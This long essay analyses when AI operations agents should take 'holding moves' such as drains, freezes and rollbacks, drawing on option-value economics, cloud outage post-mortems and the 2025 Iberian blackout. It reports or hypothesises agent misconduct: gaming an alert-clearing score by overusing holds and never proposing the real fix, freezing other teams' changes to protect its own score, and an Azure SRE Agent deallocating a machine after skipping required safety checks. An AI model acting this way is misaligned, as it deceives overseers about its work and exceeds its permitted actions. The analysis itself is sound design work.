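Nobody seems to have published this probability for general operations agents. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 language-model systems by what they did in tests rather than what their designers intended. Fourteen only gave advice, and six could investigate but not change anything. The other two could make changes, but neither had been tested in a controlled production comparison that measured recovery and harm. Bilal and colleagues count five of 13 systems that can draft or make changes, none of which had been tested on the whole sequence from proposal to rollback.

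The accuracy figures for Defender, *SENTINEL-RL* and Malik's network agents are above the thresholds in the original example, but these systems choose from short lists of actions or work on familiar kinds of incident. Ranganathan and colleagues found that 48% of their incidents needed no technical action, so an agent that held on every alert could be right at most about 52% of the time. That accuracy is high enough if someone reviews each hold promptly, but far too low otherwise.

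Test results can also make an agent look better than it will be in production. Bilal and colleagues give an invented example with 20 faulty network changes and 20 healthy ones. A system that rolls back 18 of the faulty changes and 2 of the healthy ones is right in 90% of its rollbacks. If only one change in ten is faulty in production, the same system will roll back about nine faulty changes and nine healthy ones for every hundred changes, so only half its rollbacks will be right. The same would happen to an agent that pauses releases.

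### What waiting is worth

A more general argument for keeping options open comes from economists who studied whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that planners undervalue preservation if they ignore what they might learn later. They can build next year if the land turns out to have little natural value, but they can't restore the land after building on it.

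Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to two periods. A planner can build now, or wait until the uncertainty is gone and then choose. The option value is

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where B₀ and B₁ are the later benefits of leaving the land alone and of building on it, and E is an average over the possible futures. The first term is the average result of choosing after the news arrives, and the second is the result of making the choice that looks best beforehand. The difference is never negative, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

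In the checkout example, the commitment is raising the connection limit. An operator can lower the limit again, but can't recover the sales lost if the database collapses in the meantime. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the new version is at fault and a 30% chance that the database is. Raising the limit gains $20,000 in the first case and costs $40,000 in the second, so raising it immediately gains $2,000 on average. An operator who learns the cause first will raise it only when it helps, which gains $14,000 on average, so the information is worth $12,000.

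Waiting ten minutes for that information costs $10,000 at the model's normal rate of loss, $3,000 with a fitting hold and $15,000 with a false hold. With a false hold, the agent would have done better to raise the limit immediately. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning while waiting from the net value of waiting. Here the value of learning is $12,000 in every case, so a good hold is useful largely because it makes waiting cheaper. The net gain over immediate action is $2,000 with no hold and $9,000 with a fitting hold.

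The argument has two conditions, and a hold can fail either. The first is that new information must arrive during the hold. Fisher stresses that postponing has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting, and OECD guidance on the subject likewise treats the chance to learn as essential. If the engineer sleeps through the alarm and the agent stops investigating, the hold only postpones the same uncertain choice.

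Zhao and colleagues warn that operational actions change the evidence available for later decisions, and a hold can do this too. Draining zone A tests its database without customers, but it also removes the traffic that might reveal a fault in the new version. A restart erases whatever the program held in memory.

The other condition is that the hold itself destroys nothing. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) studies pollution, where failing to act can do permanent damage. It compares the value of later information if the authority controls pollution now with its value if it doesn't, and the difference can favour either choice. A freeze keeps more options open than doing nothing when a bug is corrupting data, but an agent that drops orders from a full queue loses them for good, so the same reasoning favours leaving the queue alone.

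The lakes also recover slowly. After the pollution stops, algae stay above their earlier level for some time, and trout may never return if another species has taken their place. In online services, an action can have milder lingering effects even after someone reverses it. While a zone is idle, its caches (stores of recently used data) go out of date, so the zone can be slow for a while after its customers return.

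### Low-risk and high-risk actions

Bilal and colleagues class actions with well-tested rollback paths as low-risk. They propose that each organisation put its other permitted mitigations in a high-risk set. These are changes that alter the assumptions the system relies on to work correctly, or that have "long-tailed side effects". Their examples are changes to a database's structure, broad policy changes and permanent configuration edits.

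They then suggest choosing the permitted action with the lowest value of

Impact + λ × Risk,

where λ is a number that sets how heavily risk counts. The organisation has to estimate both terms and λ from its own data. A separate gate must also allow the action, and a good score can't make up for failing the gate. The gate might check that response times will probably stay within their limit, that the number of affected users is below a cap and that critical services will remain reachable.

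Bilal and colleagues insist that software outside the model enforce the division as a policy, instead of leaving it to an instruction in the agent's prompt. This seems right, since an agent can misread an instruction, and text planted in a ticket or log might cause it to ignore one.

The two sets don't match the division between holding moves and repairs. A drain would usually count as low-risk, even at peak traffic. The checks on users and response times are more useful here because they limit x, the harm from a false hold, at the moment the agent acts. The model's other main quantity is the chance that the hold fits, which needs a separate check of the evidence.

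### Why an agent might hold too often

In the model, a well-designed agent holds only when doing so lowers the expected loss. An agent that earns a point each time an alert clears gains a point whenever a hold fits and loses none for a false hold, because x falls on customers and the score doesn't include their losses. This agent scores best by holding whenever there is any chance of a fit, but holding lowers the service's expected loss only when that chance is at least 42%, or 74% without a review.

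The approval gate makes this worse. A repair waits ten minutes for a person, who may refuse it, and then takes another hour, while a hold takes effect almost immediately without approval. If the company counts how many alerts clear within 15 minutes, repairs in this example never count, so a hold with a 10% chance of fitting scores higher on average than a repair that is certain to work.

A hold that clears the alert also removes the agent's reason to look for the cause. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release never discards objects from memory. Payments slow down, the checkout program retries them, and the extra requests slow everything further. Restarting part of the service helps for a while, but only rolling back the release removes the cause. If the rule allowed restarts without approval, an agent could keep clearing this alert, build up an excellent record and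 never propose the rollback.

Such a score matters even if no agent is trained on it, because engineers rewrite prompts and choose between models by looking at results, and on Malik's ladder the success rate helps determine how much an agent may do alone. Google's comparison with engineers' own choices is harder to exploit.

An incentive to overuse holds doesn't mean that any particular agent will, since a language model may be cautious for other reasons. But gates do change how agents behave. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that users had falsely accused of mistakes, a gate on irreversible actions alone cut needless corrections by about 72%.

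Some overuse of holds would also be acceptable, as Mace's advice to hesitant engineers implies. Pausing a release unnecessarily does little harm, so an agent that pauses too readily may be better than a person who waits too long to do so.

### How small holds add up

The model covers one hold at a time, but an agent may make many. Ten holds that each remove 3% of the remaining capacity together remove about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of the original capacity, even though each would pass a rule that limits any single action to 5%.

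The harm grows unevenly. If traffic needs 70% of the original capacity, the first few holds have almost no effect on customers. After the tenth, traffic uses about 95% of the remaining capacity. The twelfth leaves only 69% of the original capacity, so requests fail or pile up. An agent that judged the twelfth hold by the effects of the first would badly underestimate x. Several agents could reach this point faster if each tracked only its own holds.

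Mistakes also accumulate. If each hold independently has a 90% chance of being right, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten is wrong. Freezes and pins don't reduce capacity as shedding does, but ten pinned programs may all be missing the same security update.

### Blocking other people's changes

An agent might also hold to protect its future options, even when no fault justifies it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, call this problem "interference". It arises from a sensible-looking attempt to make agents careful.

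*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) considers agents that receive their task reward r minus a penalty β × d, where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes that people make, so it gains by preventing them.

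They demonstrated this in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. But nobody can restore the sushi once the customer eats it, so an agent with this penalty takes the dish off the belt.

An operations agent might block another team's release to protect its own score. Suppose the score rewards the agent for being able to return the system to its 03:00 state, and another team plans to make a healthy but irreversible database change at 04:00. The agent can protect its score by freezing the change, even though the change is unrelated to any fault. The split rule would allow this because a freeze doesn't need approval, and in the log it might look like ordinary caution.

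In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) formally define an agent's incentive to interfere. They remove the task reward and leave only the extra reward for keeping options open. The agent has an incentive to interfere if it can then get more reward than it would by following a default course, such as doing nothing. Their solution gives the agent credit for a possible future task only if it could also have achieved that task after following the default. They prove that this removes the incentive when the outcome of every action is certain, but a live service does not meet that condition.

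A baseline in which the agent never acted may also give it a reason to undo its own good work. In one of the 2018 examples, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back on the belt because it would have broken without the agent. An operations agent with the same flaw might stop a faulty release, earn the reward and then let the release continue.

The 2018 paper avoids this by comparing each step with doing nothing at that step. But Krakovna and colleagues later found a problem with this approach. In their example, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. A forgotten hold is similar. If an agent drains zone A at 03:15 and zones B and C can't cope at midday, the overload has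 become the default, and the agent has no reason to return the customers. Comparing with the situation before the drain would give it a reason to do so.

These experiments used simple agents in tiny simulated worlds. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when testing finished agents rather than during training. Interference by operations agents is therefore a prediction from theory, though a company could easily create the incentive to interfere by rewarding an agent for keeping its service stable.

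### Making the agent pay for holding

The most direct remedy is to charge the agent for the time it holds. Suppose it earns $700, the amount saved, for each minute of a fitting hold and pays a flat fee for each minute of any hold. With a fee of about $290, the agent gains from holding only when the chance of a fit is above 42%, which is the right threshold if a person reviews the hold promptly. Charging the full $500 that a false hold costs would raise the threshold to 71% and discourage many useful holds. At peak traffic, when a mistake adds $3,000 a minute, the right fee is about $570. The fee would also have to rise with the number of holds in force.

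A badly set penalty could make an agent too passive. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents granted one another favours that sometimes damaged the work of an absent team. Penalising the harmful favours cut the rate of harm in cases designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about what an earlier change had broken seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant a favour. An operations agent might benefit from seeing how many orders and how much capacity its last hold lost.

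Penalizing the agent only for false holds would be more precise, but someone has to identify them. Bilal and colleagues propose a measure of unnecessary actions, which counts an action against the agent if the incident would have gone just as well in a replay without it. This works on a test system. In production, nobody sees what would have happened without the hold, though an engineer could sometimes find out by sending 1% of customers back to the drained zone.

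It would also help not to treat an incident as finished just because the alert has stopped. Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when the service meets its target again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable level. They also list the rate of side effects among the measures for judging a mitigation. A company could go further and keep the incident open until someone has lifted every hold. This would give the agent an incentive to propose the repair, but also to lift a hold too early, so a person or a separate program should confirm that the fault is gone. Since any score can be set wrongly, firm limits on how many holds an agent can have in force, and for how long, are a useful safeguard.

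## Outages in which the holding move did the harm

The model depends on two assumptions, that an appropriate hold reduces the loss and that a company knows roughly how much a mistaken one adds to it. Post-mortems, the reports companies publish after outages, give reason to doubt both. In several large outages since October 2025, a control meant to limit damage caused the outage or prolonged it.

These reports show that such failures happen, but not how often, because companies write post-mortems about serious outages and rarely about a drain that worked without customers noticing. People or ordinary automation made most of the moves described here, and a language-model agent made only one. Some of the moves fit the definition of a hold only loosely, because nobody was responding to an emergency at the time.

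### A kill switch used on a new type of rule

Cloudflare runs a network that passes traffic between websites and their visitors. On 5 December 2025 it returned errors for 25 minutes to customers who account for about 28% of its web traffic.

According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage began with an attempt to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building web pages. Cloudflare's firewall holds the contents of each request in memory while inspecting them, and engineers were gradually rolling out an increase in the size limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so they switched its rules off, since no customer traffic depended on the tool.

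The engineers followed the standard procedure and used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems. It had helped in earlier incidents. Most firewall rules block a request, log it or skip it, but the test rules ran from a rule whose action was "execute", which starts another set of rules. Nobody had applied the kill switch to a rule of that type before.

The software skipped the execute rule as intended, so the rule produced no result. A later piece of code tried to update that result without checking that it existed. The update failed, and visitors got an error page instead of the website. The bug had been in the code for many years without causing trouble. It affected only customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and its standard set of firewall rules.

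The setting reached the whole network within about a minute, at 08:48 UTC. Automated alerts followed at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later.

Cloudflare rolled out the change that looked risky gradually, but sent the one that looked harmless to every server at once. The second change used a reversible off switch with a good record, but that record came from other types of rule. A company that lets agents freeze, shed or pin without approval risks the same mistake if it also lets them skip the usual precautions whenever an action only turns something off.

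Kill switches are still worth having. In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), the reliability writer Lorin Hochstein argues that every system eventually does something unexpected, and that operators can cope better if they can change its behaviour while it runs.

### Health checks that removed working machines

Taking a faulty machine out of service is one of the most common forms of shedding. Large services do it automatically, using health checks that regularly test each machine and remove those that fail. During AWS's outage in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025, health checks removed machines that were working.

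AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* dates the start of the outage to 11:48 PM Pacific time, when a timing fault in an automatic system erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database service that much of AWS depends on. Engineers had restored the address by 2:25 AM, but by then the systems that start new machines had a large backlog. From about 5:30 AM, new machines started up before their network connections were ready.

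Some of these machines joined the system that runs health checks for Network Load Balancer, a service that spreads incoming connections across many machines. Checks then failed even though the load balancers and the machines behind them were healthy. The results flipped between failing and passing, so the system kept removing capacity and putting it back. The flipping overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered automatic failover, which took capacity in whole zones out of service. Applications without enough capacity in their remaining zones began to lose connections.

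Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off the automatic failover, which returned the healthy capacity to service and ended the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 PM, after new machines were starting normally. In the meantime, callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence, partly because of the load balancers. AWS doesn't say how many customers were affected.

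Azure had a similar failure on 29 September 2026 in its Sweden Central region. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) explains that a planned deployment cleared a program's caches at the busiest time of day. Traffic to a service behind Azure's AI models rose to about 20 times its normal level, and the service's machines ran out of network connections. A health check required each machine to connect to a database. The database was working, but machines with no connections left couldn't reach it, so they failed the check and restarted. That left fewer machines to handle the same traffic, and more of them failed.

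Customers had errors and delays for almost six hours, from 10:03 to 15:58 UTC. Engineers tried adding machines and memory, without success. At 15:40 they changed the check so that it no longer depended on the database, and the service recovered 18 minutes later.

In both outages, the automatic removals made the evidence for further removals look stronger. An agent could fall into the same loop if it drained each machine that failed a check and treated the next failure as confirmation. But an agent that reads logs might do better than a fixed rule, because it could detect that half a zone had failed within a minute and treat the check itself as possibly faulty. Neither outage tested this, because no agent was involved.

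Shedding also helped during the AWS outage. At 4:14 AM engineers limited incoming work to the overloaded system that manages machine launches and restarted parts of it, and the system had recovered by 5:28 AM. But the limit blocked many customers' requests for new machines, and engineers didn't remove it completely until 1:50 PM.

### Acting on the wrong target

The one case that involves a language-model agent comes from Microsoft's work with Azure SRE Agent. Microsoft had instructed the agent to deallocate virtual machines only after five safety checks. Deallocating a machine means stopping it and giving up the hardware it runs on. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped and called a person, but it recalled a past case that looked similar, in which deallocating had been safe, and deallocated the machine.

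An ordinary script would probably have halted with an error at the fourth check. The agent could continue because it can reason by analogy, which also makes it useful when a fault doesn't match any written procedure. Microsoft doesn't say what the machine was doing or whether anyone lost service, so the case is better evidence of how an agent can go wrong than of how much damage follows. The action also took a path that Microsoft's approval policy never intercepted, so an approval gate on deallocation would have made a difference only if it covered that path too.

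Ordinary automation also picks wrong targets, sometimes on a much larger scale. In February 2026, a routine Azure job was closing public access to storage accounts that didn't need it. According to a preliminary review in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a data fault put the wrong accounts on the job's list. Some of those accounts held small programs that new virtual machines download during setup, so customers could no longer reliably start or add machines. The job was supposed to move region by region, but the same fault quickly spread it to every region of Azure's public cloud.

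The problem began at 19:46 UTC on 2 February. Engineers stopped the job at 21:18 and had reopened all the accounts by 00:30. The job was routine security work rather than a response to an incident, but an agent that isolates a machine or suspends an account relies on the same kind of list.

Three months later, on 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts other people's applications, partly on Google's machines. Many other accounts were suspended too. Railway's website, databases and everything it ran on Google's machines stopped, according to the company's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026).

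Applications that Railway hosted outside Google Cloud kept working at first. But the machines that directed visitors to them got their routes from a program on Google Cloud and could store those routes only temporarily. The stored routes began to expire at 22:35 UTC, and eventually nobody could reach any application on Railway, including those still running. The suspension therefore affected far more than the account Google had suspended. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported that Google had not publicly explained the suspension.

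### What happens when a hold ends

Google restored Railway's access at 22:29, ten minutes after Railway's engineers found the cause, but the outage lasted until 06:14 the next morning. Lifting the suspension didn't restart anything, so disks, machines and networks each had to be recovered separately. Khanduri and De Arkland were still waiting to learn whether some of the delay was on Google's side.

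The recovery then ran into a second automatic hold. Railway's cache had emptied during the outage, so its software sent a burst of requests to GitHub, where many of its customers keep their code. GitHub began limiting those requests, which kept some users from logging in and stopped new builds. Railway had also paused customers' deployments as a holding move of its own, so that the queued work wouldn't all start at once.

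In Azure's February outage, too, ending the hold caused a second failure. As engineers reopened the storage accounts, delayed work overwhelmed a service in the eastern United States that gives programs their login credentials. Automatic retries then spread the overload to the west. This second outage lasted from 00:08 to 06:05 UTC. Engineers twice added capacity, but the backlog overwhelmed it both times. They finally restored the service by shedding all its traffic, letting its machines recover, and then returning the traffic gradually.

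A freeze can likewise cause problems when it ends. Before 30 September 2026, Azure had paused operating system updates for a group of its network gateways, which connect customers' networks to its cloud. When the pause expired, many updates resumed within a short time. Each one restarted a gateway, which then had to fetch its settings from a shared service. An earlier change had slowed that service down, and it couldn't keep up with the requests.

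Some customers lost their connections altogether. Gateways come in pairs so that one can work while the other updates, but Azure marked the first gateway as healthy before it had recovered its settings. The update then moved on to the second, leaving neither gateway with a route to the customer's network.

The incident lasted from 20:30 to 02:15 UTC and affected at least 33 regions. Pausing the updates again at 21:45 and moving traffic elsewhere brought only temporary relief. The incident ended when engineers rolled back the change that had slowed the shared service. One hold that did help in the meantime was the affected gateways' fallback to stored copies of their last working settings, which let them reconnect after about half an hour of failed attempts.

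The hold's expiry started the surge here, although an expiry time is a sensible way to keep people from forgetting a hold. In the checkout example, the agent's pause might hold back a dozen unrelated releases by morning. If they all start when the pause ends, the engineer could face a second incident whose cause is hard to identify. The order in which the engineer undoes the agent's moves also matters. Returning zone A's customers before someone has fixed the new version would restart the original fault, while removing the pin first might let an automatic process install that version in zones B and C.

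### Freezes that keep repairs out

Azure Front Door directs visitors to customers' websites from more than 200 locations. On 29 October 2025 a bad configuration spread through it and cut off every application that depended on it. Microsoft then stopped customers from changing their settings until 5 November. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) call the freeze a difficult decision, made so that engineers could install safeguards before another bad configuration got through.

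The freeze probably made sense for Microsoft, but it shifted part of the burden to customers. On the third day, Podlawski (2025) asked on Microsoft's help forum how much longer the freeze would last. A customer whose own server failed that week couldn't change Front Door's settings to send visitors to another one. Microsoft deliberately kept changes slow even after the freeze. In December, a new setting took about 45 minutes to reach every location, up from 5 to 10 minutes previously.

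This freeze didn't delay Microsoft's own repair, but at Cloudflare, locks that were already in place slowed the response to the December outage and to a longer one on 18 November. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that in both cases the company's security systems kept staff from tools they needed to fix the problem. In November, customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel couldn't change their settings either, because the login page used a Cloudflare bot-screening tool that was down.

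Those locks were permanent security controls, and neither case clearly shows an emergency freeze delaying the repair of the fault that prompted it. But an agent could easily cause such a delay. If at 03:12 it suspended the account that deploys software, the engineer who approved a new limit at 03:45 would first have to find out why the deployment failed and then get the account released. As in the earlier model, a delay of about 15 minutes could cancel the benefit of holding without approval.

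A freeze can let some changes through. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta narrowed the code freezes it uses at busy times of year. A statistical model estimates how likely each change is to cause an outage, based on factors such as earlier outages in the same code and the number of files involved. Low-risk changes go ahead, and developers can still release some riskier ones if they explain why.

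During a holiday freeze that ended in January 2023, Meta used a model to choose which changes to hold back, and it held back only 16% of them. Compared with the year before, 42% more changes went live and outages fell by 52%. Other things may have changed between the two years, so the improvement can't all be credited to the model. But a test on past data also favored the model. When experts chose which files to protect, they held back 27% of changes and caught 38% of those that later caused outages. The model would have caught 61% while holding back the same number.

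Meta's model still missed about two harmful changes in five, and it was built for planned freezes rather than emergencies. Even so, Meta's approach suggests that an agent should usually freeze the release it suspects and leave other teams' work alone. Meta also judges changes by risk, whether they are fixes or new features.

### Pins and the patches they miss

A pin can be harmless when an agent sets it and become dangerous later without anyone changing it. Suppose the agent pins zones B and C to the old version, and the engineer repairs zone A but leaves the pin in place. A week later, the company releases a version that closes a security hole. Zone A installs it, but the pin stops B and C from doing so. Their monitoring graphs still look normal, because a missing patch doesn't slow anything down or cause errors.

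On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, released a fix for two flaws that let attackers run their own programs on a server without logging in. Kelly (2026), in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, reported a severity score of 9.2 out of 10 and official advice to install the fix at once or take systems offline. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reported that several security companies had also seen attempts before the fix came out.

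Until the fix came out, a pinned server was no worse off than the others. After that, the effect of a pin depended on how old the pinned version was. A server pinned to an earlier release of PHP 8.3 needed only a small update, to 8.3.36, once someone removed the pin. But PHP's developers fixed only version 8.2 and later, leaving sites on 8.1 or older without an official patch. Jadin (2026) reports in *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* that Reclaim Hosting, which runs websites for its customers, therefore had to move its managed sites to 8.2, a bigger change with more chance of breaking something. The company had patched its shared and managed hosting within a day and found no sign of a break-in.

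Rolling back can also remove a security patch. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed batch of code changes). Suppose a company releases 40 changes in a day, and the 12th causes an outage that nobody notices until evening. Rolling back to the version before the 12th removes 29 changes, 28 of which didn't cause the outage. If the 31st was a security fix, the rollback restores the vulnerability it fixed.

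Google proposes using a feature flag or a small AI-written patch for the one bad change. The patch is a repair, so the split rule would require a person to approve it. If the rule counted rollback as a holding move, the agent could roll back the security fix without approval while the patch waited.

A pin can also preserve a bad configuration. Front Door keeps a copy of the last configuration that passed its checks to fall back on. In the October 2025 outage, the bad configuration passed every check because the crash it caused was delayed. Tiwari and colleagues explain that by the time of the crash, it had replaced the safe copy. An agent that then pinned the service to its "last known good" settings would have kept the bad configuration in place.

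Installing every patch immediately is also risky. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported in November that companies were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and that some of the patches were causing outages. Cloudflare's December outage also began with hurried security work. A short pin while someone tests a patch can be reasonable, as long as a named person is responsible for ending it.

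### Six ways a hold can fail

The cases suggest six ways a hold can do harm. The last column is a judgement about whether requiring approval before the hold would have prevented the harm.

| How the hold fails | Example | Effect in the model | Would approval have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses an untested path | Cloudflare's kill switch | Even a well-chosen hold can increase the loss | Probably not |
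| It hits the wrong target | Railway's suspension | The hold is less likely to fit | Probably, if someone checked the target |
| It removes needed capacity | AWS's load balancers | A false hold costs more | Perhaps, for the largest removals |
| It blocks the repair | Locked tools at Cloudflare | The repair takes longer | Only if the reviewer foresaw it |
| Exposure grows while it lasts | Servers pinned to old PHP versions | The cost rises with time | No, because the harm comes later |
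| It ends badly | Azure's gateway updates | A second loss follows the first | Only approval for ending it |

The outages in the table only weakly support making agents ask before every hold. Cloudflare's engineers chose the kill switch themselves and followed their procedure, so a reviewer would probably have approved it. Someone who looked up Railway before suspending it might well have decided not to, but nobody could have reviewed each of AWS's removals as the health checks alternated between passing and failing. Delay would also have done harm, as it does in the model.

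People can also undo a hold that is working. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before its larger outage, Front Door's protection system stopped a faulty configuration from spreading. Engineers then bypassed that protection when they cleaned up the stuck data by hand. The fault spread and disrupted about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa.

It may be more useful for the split rule to separate holds that an organisation has practised on the same kind of target from holds that it hasn't. Pausing a release has a known effect if engineers do it every week. Turning off an unusual rule on every server at once also counts as a holding move, but it is untested. A company could let an agent make the familiar moves alone, and have it try unfamiliar ones on a small part of the system first.

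In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts an outage too complicated for the language-model agents handling it, in which they make things worse before any person joins. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done about it, perhaps while the agents kept trying. This is only a forecast, and Hochstein has in mind agents that may try any remedy. Agents limited to holding would leave engineers a simpler situation to sort out, but in the AWS and Sweden Central outages a single type of automatic action was enough to keep engineers busy for hours.

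## Power grids, stock markets, internet routing and smart contracts

Power companies, stock exchanges and internet operators have used automatic stops for decades, and some cryptocurrency projects let a few trusted people trigger a similar stop. As with Microsoft Defender, the stop is quick and someone else usually has to do the repair. These fields have had both successes and failures. Some of the failures happened because people who expected a stop changed their behaviour before it came, a cause that rarely appears in post-mortems of online services.

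| Field | What stops | Trigger | Who or what restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Supply to some customers | Frequency falls below a set level | Control-room operators |
| Stock markets | All trading | An index falls by a set percentage | The exchange, at a set time |
| Internet routing | Use of an unstable route | A penalty score passes a limit | A timer |
| Smart contracts (Compound) | Some functions of a program | A few trusted people decide | A vote |

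### Disconnecting customers to save a power grid

Europe's power grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles of current a second. Its large generators turn in step, and the frequency shows whether they are supplying as much power as customers are using. If a big power station fails, the remaining generators slow down under the extra load and the frequency drops. Spanish generators must stay connected down to 47.5 Hz. Below that, they may disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

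Under-frequency load shedding is meant to stop the fall in frequency before it gets that far. Relays, automatic switches spread across the grid, measure the frequency and cut off a block of customers when it drops below a set level. If it keeps falling, other relays cut off more blocks until demand matches supply.

Nobody could approve these cuts in time. Just after a failure, the frequency falls by roughly

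(50 × ΔP) / (2 × H × S) Hz per second,

where ΔP is the missing power, S is the capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotating parts could replace their full output. Suppose a grid has 30 gigawatts (GW) of generators running, H is 4 seconds, and a 3 GW power station fails. If nothing else responds, the frequency passes 49 Hz after 1.6 seconds and 47.5 Hz after 4 seconds.

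Reconnecting customers is slower than disconnecting them and requires more information. A relay can cut demand without anyone knowing why the frequency fell, but an operator restoring supply needs to know how much spare generation there is and whether the lines can carry it. Reconnecting too many customers at once would push the frequency down again.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, affecting over 50 million people. Load shedding activated in both countries but did not stop the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official findings by the association of Europe's grid operators, attributes this failure to the blackout's "overvoltage nature". Load shedding is meant to correct a shortage of power, but this collapse began with excessive voltage.

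Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage and producing it raises the voltage. Most customers' machines absorb it. Power lines absorb it when they carry a lot of current and produce it when they carry little. Disconnecting customers therefore tends to raise the voltage, both because their machines stop absorbing reactive power and because the lines that fed them carry less current.

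The trouble started half an hour earlier, when power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators reconnected ten high-voltage lines and reduced exports to France. They also switched off some reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the swings had lowered the voltage. These measures calmed the swings, but each also raised the voltage.

From 12:32 the voltage rose quickly. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off power plants that were supplying 355 megawatts (MW) and absorbing a good deal of reactive power. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, reports in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that the voltage there rose from below 418 kilovolts to 424. Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 MW more within the next two seconds. Each loss raised the voltage at the plants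 still connected.

Many of these disconnections were also protective. Plants disconnected to protect their own equipment, often at settings that differed from the official requirements. As with the health checks in AWS's outage, automatic protection removed one part after another until the whole system failed.

The loss of so much generation also made the frequency fall. Relays first disconnected pumps at hydroelectric plants. Red Eléctrica counted about 2,000 MW disconnected at 49.5 Hz and another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz. Relays then began cutting off customers. The frequency fell from 49 to 48 Hz in about a second and a half, passing all six levels at which customers are disconnected. The Spanish system collapsed at 12:33:24.

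Load shedding almost certainly raised the voltage further. Red Eléctrica acknowledges that it did, and that this spread the voltage problem into northern Spain. Bialek describes the same effect and adds that it caused more generators to disconnect. ENTSO-E's diagram of causes includes the loss of reactive power absorption by both customers and generators. Drawing on the panel's findings, Albustami and Taha (2025) list the disconnection of pumps and customers in *The Iberian Blackout* among the things that raised the voltage in the final minute. They also note that the relays worked correctly on the transmission grid and that overvoltage was already widespread.

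None of them estimates how much of the rise came from load shedding, but the shedding probably didn't decide the outcome. Spain had lost synchronism with France, meaning their generators no longer turned in step, about half a second before the frequency reached the first shedding level. Red Eléctrica argues that the loss of generation had already doomed the system. That fits the timing, although the company has an interest in blaming the power plants. In April 2026 Spain's regulator began investigating Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements.

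In the earlier model's terms, load shedding suits a shortage of power but was a false hold in the overvoltage collapse. The relays could not detect the difference because they measure only frequency. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that load shedding also often disconnects rooftop solar along with the surrounding homes, so the grid loses generation when it needs it most. The panel recommends relays that account for this, and defence plans that also react to fast changes in voltage.

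Part of the problem was that other controls were too slow because they depended on people, so it would be wrong to conclude that people should have approved the disconnections. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch on the rest by hand. The panel wants the reactors to switch automatically. Operators had also asked for a gas-fired plant to help control the voltage in the south, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

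Restoration took more than 15 hours in Spain, although the collapse had taken less than 90 seconds. Operators tried to restart several regions from their own power plants, but some attempts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal's grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's transmission system at about 04:00. Failed telephone systems slowed the work, and so did solar panels that nobody could control, which upset the balance in small, newly restored areas.

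### Trading halts and the magnet effect

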